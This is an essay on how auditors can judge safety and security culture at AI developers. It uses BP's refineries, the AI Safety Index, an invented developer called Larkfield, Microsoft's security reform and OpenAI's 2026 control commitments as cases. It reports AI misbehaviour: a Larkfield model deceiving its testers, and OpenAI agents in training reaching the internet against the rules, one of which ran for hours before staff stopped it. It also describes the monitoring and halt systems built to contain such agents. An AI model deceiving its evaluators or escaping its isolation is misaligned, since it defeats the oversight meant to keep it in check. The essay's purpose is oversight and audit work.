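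The panel concluded that BP had not adequately made process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases) a core value across the five refineries. BP had paid more attention to personal safety, such as preventing falls, and had wrongly taken its improving injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a drop in offensive chatbot answers as evidence that its agents will not break into other companies' systems.

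The panel described an open and trusting environment at BP's Cherry Point refinery, in Washington State, but found that BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. It still found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, including Cherry Point. Good relations between workers and managers are therefore not enough to ensure process safety. Because culture can differ between sites, an auditor should also report on each part of a company separately before judging the whole.

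The panel's main limitation is that it did not examine other oil companies in the same way, so it could compare BP with a standard of good practice but could not show that BP was worse than its rivals. The panel wrote that it did not believe such deficiencies were limited to BP. It also found no sign that anyone at the company had acted in bad faith, which suggests that a safety culture can be poor even when people act in good faith.

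### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index covers nine developers but has much less access to each. The Future of Life Institute gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

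The table gives the overall results and the grades for governance and accountability, the area closest to culture. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
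| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades can mislead. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and the institute lists its grade as a C+ in one place and a C in another. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. With only seven graders, gaps this small probably mean nothing. The larger gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is more credible.

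Trends need similar caution. Anthropic scored 2.13 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), 2.64 in the July 2025 edition and 2.66 a year later. OpenAI's score rose from 1.32 to 2.10 and then to 2.28. But the 2024 edition used 42 indicators, and the panel has changed since then, so changes in method may explain some of the increase.

A low grade can also reflect either poor practice or a lack of disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell which, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. In governance, the weakest companies' grades depended largely on missing evidence. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. An auditor with access to such a company should treat its F as a reason to investigate its practices rather than as a finding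 that they are poor.

According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), public assessments of AI companies all run into a lack of transparency about internal practices. The institute says that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights. The Index therefore leaves out much of what a security auditor most needs to know.

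Critics also question the institute's neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent people who share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Refusing either request is weak evidence of carelessness. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can build in their own controls. This is a fair point about who should add safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

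The grades for current harms rely partly on standard tests of how models respond to dangerous requests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five such tests and found that a model's score depends on how testers run the test. The institute also doesn't publish each reviewer's grades, which makes it hard to trace a result back to the evidence. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains its score on every criterion, though it covers only companies' written frameworks. A culture auditor should also explain the score on each criterion.

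### A worked audit of an invented developer

Suppose auditors examine Larkfield, an invented company that trains frontier models. They have read two years of records and interviewed 30 randomly chosen employees. For each of eight findings, the table gives the most plausible explanation that would change how the finding looks, and what the auditors learned when they tested that explanation.

| Finding | Other explanation | Result of a further check | Reading and confidence |
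|---|---|---|---|
| Managers refused 9 of 20 security requests and 10 of 50 product requests | Security staff ask for more than they need | Six of the nine concerned risks that managers had rated severe | Unfavorable, high |
| The team monitoring AI agents got 95% of the compute it requested | The team had given up asking for more | Early drafts of its budget asked for no more | Favorable, moderate |
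| Only 2 of 30 promotion cases mentioned security or safety | Managers reward this work with bonuses | Product teams had received no such bonuses | Unfavorable, moderate |
| Larkfield delayed a model by five weeks because it deceived testers | The company was short of chips anyway | Chips were ready, and a launch partner charged a penalty | Favorable, high |
| 70 of 200 serious security flaws were past their deadline | Larkfield had too few engineers | The same engineers fixed payment faults within a day | Unfavorable, high |
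| 12 of 40 people with temporary access to model weights had kept it for over a year | Their research required it | Eight of the 12 had changed projects | Unfavorable, moderate |
| 27 of 30 interviewees described a concern that managers had answered | Managers had coached them | Records showed a response to 17 of 20 sampled concerns | Favorable, moderate |
| The website claimed quarterly reviews of access to weights, but staff had stopped them | The web team did not know | The head of security knew for four months before correcting it | Unfavorable, moderate |

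"High" means that different kinds of records agree and the auditors have largely ruled out the other explanation. "Moderate" means that the evidence comes mainly from one kind of record or that the other explanation could still be partly true. The auditors would use "low" for a finding that depended on one person's memory.

Five findings are unfavorable and three are favorable, but the auditors should look for shared causes before weighing them, rather than simply count them. The refused requests, late repairs and forgotten access all involve the infrastructure department, whose head had stopped most maintenance so that engineers could build a new training cluster. Larkfield's chief executive approved the stoppage for six months and then extended it twice. The auditors should therefore treat these three findings as one line of evidence. It is strong evidence because the records show that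 the company chose the cluster over security.

The favorable findings mostly concern safety rather than security. Larkfield gave its monitoring team enough compute and delayed a launch when a model misbehaved. It may have a reasonably good safety culture and a poor security culture, and an average grade would hide that difference. The promotion cases complicate this reading, since they suggest that product teams reward neither safety nor security work. The delayed launch shows that leaders can put safety first despite those incentives, but one launch doesn't show that they usually do.

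The auditors could write this conclusion:

> Larkfield deprioritized the security of its internal systems for 18 months. Managers postponed repairs to serious known flaws so that engineers could build a training cluster, and nobody accepted the resulting risk in writing. The auditors have high confidence in this finding. They found no similar pattern in how Larkfield tests and monitors its models, but they have only moderate confidence in this because they examined just one release in detail. Promotion practices may discourage security and safety work, but the auditors cannot say how much this affected decisions. The head of security left a false public claim uncorrected for four months. The auditors found no evidence that anyone intended to mislead customers when Larkfield first published it. They did not compare Larkfield with other developers and could not rule out deliberate deception.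 These findings expire after 12 months, or sooner if Larkfield reorganizes its infrastructure department or moves its model weights.

The first finding would be much weaker if the chief executive had ended the stoppage after six months, or had read a list of the overdue flaws and signed a risk acceptance before extending it. Larkfield might then have made a defensible choice that the auditors disliked. The conclusion also implies that Larkfield needs to restart maintenance and give somebody the authority to object to the next stoppage, whereas security training for all staff would change little.

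The expiry date follows advice from Brundage and colleagues, who warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding and withdrawing the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. For culture and governance, they suggest periodic in-depth reviews, with an extra review after a major release or serious incident.

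### Which cyber indicators transfer to AI developers

Indicators transfer best when they concern how people make decisions, and worst when they assume that engineers know how to fix the problem.

| Cyber indicator | Transfer | Use at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests for known risks | Good | Use it unchanged, and add requests for compute |
| Time from a warning to a decision | Good | Include warnings about models as well as intruders |
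| False public statements left uncorrected | Good | Include claims in reports on new models |
| Age of unfixed flaws | Good for computer systems, partial for models | For a fault in a model, count the days until someone contained it |
| Security's share of spending | Needs changing | Add compute and senior researchers' time |
| Security delays to a product launch | Needs changing | Start the clock when staff first use the model internally |
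| Charging customers for security logs | Needs changing | Look at who receives records of what AI agents did |
| Comparison with competitors | Needs changing | Add an outside standard, since all developers may be racing |
| Compliance with the company's own policy | Fails alone | Check whether the company rewrote the policy before it would have broken it |
| Years without a serious incident | Fails | Replace it with near misses and who discovered them |

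The last indicator is weak in ordinary cybersecurity and almost useless at an AI developer. Each new model can do things that its predecessor could not, so five incident-free years with weaker models provide little reassurance about the next one.

### How indicators lose their value

Indicators also become less informative once companies know about them. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the Index's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. That may well make them safer. But a company may also publish a whistleblower policy because the Index gives credit for one, and an auditor can then infer less from the policy about the company's priorities.

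If a company fixes security flaws faster because somebody measures its repair time, its customers are safer whatever its motive. But the auditor can then no longer treat repair time as a sign of how the company handles work that nobody measures, and has to find other evidence of that.

Documents and totals lose their value as evidence fastest because they are easy to change. Evidence of a sacrifice, such as a delayed launch that cost money, stays useful longer, and so do records that outsiders hold. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria to resist gaming, and want auditors to define their own measures instead of merely confirming the company's. Complete secrecy would be unfair, though, because a company cannot meet a standard it has never seen. A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard and the subjects of the audit but keep the sample secret until the company has preserved its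 records. For example, the company would know that the auditor will examine late repairs, but not which ten repairs the auditor will choose.

Auditors should also measure the same thing in more than one way. If the share of overdue flaws falls but outside testers keep finding old ones, staff have probably changed the ratings or the deadlines. When every developer passes a check, auditors can keep it as a minimum requirement but should stop using it to tell careful developers from careless ones.

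## Checking whether reform lasts: Microsoft since 2024

A developer that receives a judgment like Larkfield's will usually promise to change, and an auditor later has to find out whether it did. Microsoft is a useful case because it has published four progress reports since the Cyber Safety Review Board called its security culture inadequate. The board cannot check those reports because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

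### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft expanded its Secure Future Initiative a month after the board reported. In *Security above all else* (2024), the company put security ahead of "all other features," promised to consider it in hiring, and linked part of senior leaders' pay to it. The program's 28 objectives fall into six areas: identities and secrets, tenants (separate areas of a cloud service), networks, engineering systems, threat detection, and repair of flaws.

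Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the program for 11 months. Microsoft called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. The commentary *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected an earlier version of that claim because Microsoft had kept developing its main software platforms, whereas it had halted that work for its 2002 security drive. The commentator still thought the company seemed sincere. A halt is easier for outsiders to verify than a staffing figure, which depends on which tasks managers count as security.

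Microsoft also changed who is responsible for security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it set up a Cybersecurity Governance Council in September 2024 and named 13 deputy security chiefs, each covering an area such as cloud services, AI or gaming. Computer Weekly reported in April 2025 that all 14 deputies then in post had completed an inventory of their risks. A deputy with a complete inventory might well have noticed the neglected signing key from 2016.

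Charlie Bell led the initiative in its first years, but by July 2026 Microsoft had a new security chief, who was replacing top executives, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft's New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026). The article is mainly about Microsoft's business of selling security products, so it is weak evidence about how the company protects itself. An auditor should still check whether the new leaders kept the old targets.

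### Activity and results

Progress reports mix measures of activity, such as the number of people trained, with measures of results, such as the number of keys that attackers can no longer copy. The table sorts some of Microsoft's figures into these two groups.

| Microsoft's figure | Type | What an auditor would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Over 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory training (July 2026) | Activity | Do they handle a realistic test better than before? |
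| More than 350 automated detections in use (July 2026) | Activity | How long do intruders go unnoticed? |
| About 95% of the machines that sign business-account tokens moved to protected hardware (November 2025) | Result | Which machines remain, and why? |
| Standard software checks over 94% of business-account tokens inside Microsoft (November 2025) | Result | Is the email service among the rest? |
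| 72% of services use the standard log format (November 2025) | Result | Could investigators now trace a stolen key? |
| 98.7% of credentials isolated between separate environments (July 2026) | Result | What could an intruder reach with the others? |

The signing keys matter most because the 2023 intruders used a stolen one. In September 2024 Microsoft said it had updated its systems for personal and business accounts to store the keys in special hardware and replace them automatically, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. By April 2025 it had moved all the keys into protected hardware or encrypted virtual machines, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack*. Seven months later Microsoft still rated this objective "significant progress" because it had not finished moving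 the machines that use the keys.

Both statements can be true, but a reader of the first might have thought the work was complete. An auditor can check directly by listing every key that any Microsoft service still accepts, with its creation date, and then trying to log in to a test mailbox with a token signed by a retired key.

A high percentage can also leave out the cases that matter. The 2023 intrusion depended on a flaw in how one service, email, checked tokens. If email were in the remaining 6%, the flaw could remain despite a score of 94%. Similarly, the Russian hackers who reached Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023 started with an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that a strong form of this protection now covers 99.97% of user-device pairs. The auditor should ask whether that figure includes forgotten test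 accounts.

Some measures changed between reports. In November 2025 Microsoft described the isolation of its software-building systems from public code libraries as about 89% complete. In July 2026 it reported that its defaults kept 83% of those systems from reaching unapproved sources. If the two figures measure the same thing, protection got worse, but the wording differs too much for an outsider to tell whether they do. The 72% "success rate" that Microsoft reported in 2025 for fixing serious cloud flaws is also hard to compare with earlier rates, because the company had widened the program to cover more flaws. Only a rate for the original group of flaws would show whether repairs had become faster.

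The number of objectives that had reached their target, were close to it or had made significant progress rose slowly, from 16 in April 2025 to 18 in July 2026. In April 2025, five were nearing completion and 11 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five and 12. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three that had reached their target, three that were close and 12 that had made significant progress. Some objectives are much larger than others, and Microsoft decides which category each belongs in. On its online progress page, Microsoft lists 29 objectives rather than 28 and warns that they "might shift over time," so an auditor should keep a dated copy of the list.

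Geller (2026) reports in *Accountability, oversight and AI* that Microsoft's leaders say the program is producing results. Their evidence includes a nine-point rise in engineers' sentiment about security since early 2024, published in the November 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future*. A survey is relevant to culture, but these engineers know that security now counts in their performance reviews, so an auditor should see the questions and find out whether the answers were anonymous.

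Nearly all of this evidence comes from Microsoft. Its July 2026 announcement mentions no outside check of the figures. It reports that Microsoft's own security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the weaknesses found by a new AI system.

### The SharePoint attacks and the engineers in China

In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, which the victims ran on their own servers. One victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. A researcher had demonstrated the underlying flaws at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft issued a fix on July 8, but attackers got around it. Microsoft warned customers on July 19 and began releasing emergency updates the next day. It told Reuters that its first fix had not fully solved the problem. Microsoft attributed attacks to three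 groups based in China and said the cloud version of SharePoint was unaffected.

The same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers gave instructions to "digital escorts," Americans with security clearances who entered the commands but often lacked the expertise to recognize harmful ones. Microsoft replied that it had followed government requirements and told the government about the arrangement. Within days it stopped using teams in China for this work. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern and ordered an outside audit of the escort program.

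ProPublica also found that engineers in China had maintained the version of SharePoint that the hackers attacked, though it was unclear whether this was connected to the attacks. Microsoft said an engineer in the United States supervised the team and that it was moving the work elsewhere.

### What a later incident proves

Neither episode shows that the reform failed. Microsoft makes a vast amount of software that hostile governments try to break into, so it would suffer some incidents however well the reform went. A year without known incidents would also be weak evidence that the reform worked, because intruders may have gone unnoticed. An auditor learns more by asking whether the reform covered the weakness behind an incident, whether the company had already promised to fix that weakness, and whether it handled the incident better than the previous one.

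SharePoint fell partly outside the reform. The objective on repair speed covers serious flaws in cloud services, so Microsoft could meet it while leaving customers who run their own servers exposed. The incomplete fix is more worrying than the weeks it took, because it concerns the quality of Microsoft's repairs. One incomplete fix could be bad luck, so the auditor should calculate what share of serious fixes from the past two years needed a second attempt, and compare it with the share from the two years before the reform.

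The escort arrangement began long before the reform, so its existence is weak evidence of Microsoft's priorities in 2025. But an auditor can use it to check the risk inventories, which the deputy security chiefs had completed by April, three months before ProPublica's article. If the inventories included the arrangement, the auditor should find out who accepted the risk. If they left it out, they missed something that many employees must have known about. An omission would count more heavily against the reform, because the inventories were meant to find such risks.

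Microsoft's defense that it followed the government's requirements is relevant to whether it broke any rules, but it is less persuasive from a company that had promised to put security above everything else. The speed of the change suggests that Microsoft could have ended the arrangement earlier. It had moved just as quickly to offer free security logs in 2023, once the intrusion was public.

On this evidence, Microsoft has probably made the 2023 key theft much harder to repeat. The published record gives less reason to believe that the company now finds and fixes comparable weaknesses before outsiders expose them.

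### A follow-up procedure for AI developers

Microsoft's reports would be easier to judge if somebody outside the company had settled the measures at the start. An auditor can do this for an AI developer in four steps:

1. **Fix the baseline and the date.** Record how things stood before the reform, using original logs where possible, and write down exactly what the promise covers. Calculate every later result under the original definition.
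2. **Choose measures of result in advance.** Tie each one to the failure that led to the promise, and state what result would count as breaking it.
3. **Test a sample independently.** The auditor chooses the items and does the test, or watches it. If 5% of a company's systems fail, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The sample must come from a complete list, because a company can leave its worst systems off.
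4. **Return after attention has faded.** Visits after six and 18 months are reasonable, with another if the leaders of the reform depart. The company should not know the exact dates, or it could prepare for the visit and relax afterward.

The last step matters because reforms become harder to sustain when the public loses interest. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort after the Hugging Face incident looked genuine, but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The article adds that OpenAI is paying for the extra monitoring itself while it prepares to sell shares to the public. An auditor could track the fraction of computing power that goes to monitoring in the quarters before and after the sale.

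### Three promises in OpenAI's November 2026 account

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI set out how it manages its most capable models from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the document in detail. OpenAI divides the process into three stages: research inside isolated systems, use by its own staff outside those systems, and release to customers. Three of its commitments are specific enough to check.

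OpenAI's central system, Control Room, takes 35 seconds to halt a research job's output. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into the program. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company also designed the system so that the models stop if it fails.

The baseline is an incident on September 20, when an agent in training gained limited internet access. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first reached an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

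The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act. If staff spent two of those hours in September deciding whether to act, the new system would have saved at most half an hour. OpenAI's August rule also required responders to pause the activity unless they could dismiss a severe alert as false within 30 minutes. The September alert was genuine, so unless staff had rated it below severe, they missed that limit by about two hours, less than four weeks after OpenAI published the rule.

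An auditor should therefore measure the time from the alert to the model's last output, and report separately whether jobs stop within the promised 35 seconds. Unannounced drills on 59 randomly chosen jobs, some at night, would provide these measurements. The auditor should also compare the list of jobs in Control Room with the records of the software that assigns chips, because Control Room might be unable to stop a job missing from its list. At least one drill should include switching off Control Room. Repeated failures to stop jobs within 35 seconds would show that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI could keep the promise and still leave the problem unsolved if the system worked quickly but people took hours to use it.

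The second commitment is to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI restricts each model's permissions, uses separate virtual machines, and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. It has its strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. Agents had reached the internet against the rules in May, July and September 2026, so the baseline is three known failures in about five months.

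To check this promise, the auditor needs a list of every frontier training run since November 18 and the network records for each, preferably from the cloud provider, since OpenAI cannot edit the provider's copies. An outside tester should also attempt a harmless connection from a sample of training environments. A successful connection, or an exception that let a run go online, would be evidence of a broken promise. A blocked attempt by a model does not break the promise and may show that the barriers work. OpenAI could also technically keep the promise by reclassifying training as staff use, where models may reach the internet, so the auditor should look for models that continued to learn after the reclassification.

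OpenAI's third commitment is that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The move to staff use deserves the closest attention because 日本時事新聞 reports that models at that stage can reach the company's internal chats, its source code and the internet. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow its reasoning. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, but not necessarily all of them.

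For each model, the auditor should compare the date the review was completed with the date an employee first used the model outside isolation. If even a small group of engineers used it before the review was complete, OpenAI broke the promise. The dates cannot show whether the review was serious, so the auditor should also read the results the reviewers saw and check whether they ever sent a model back or imposed conditions. If every model passed unchanged, the auditor could give a fresh team the evidence from one review, without the decision, and ask whether they would have approved the model.
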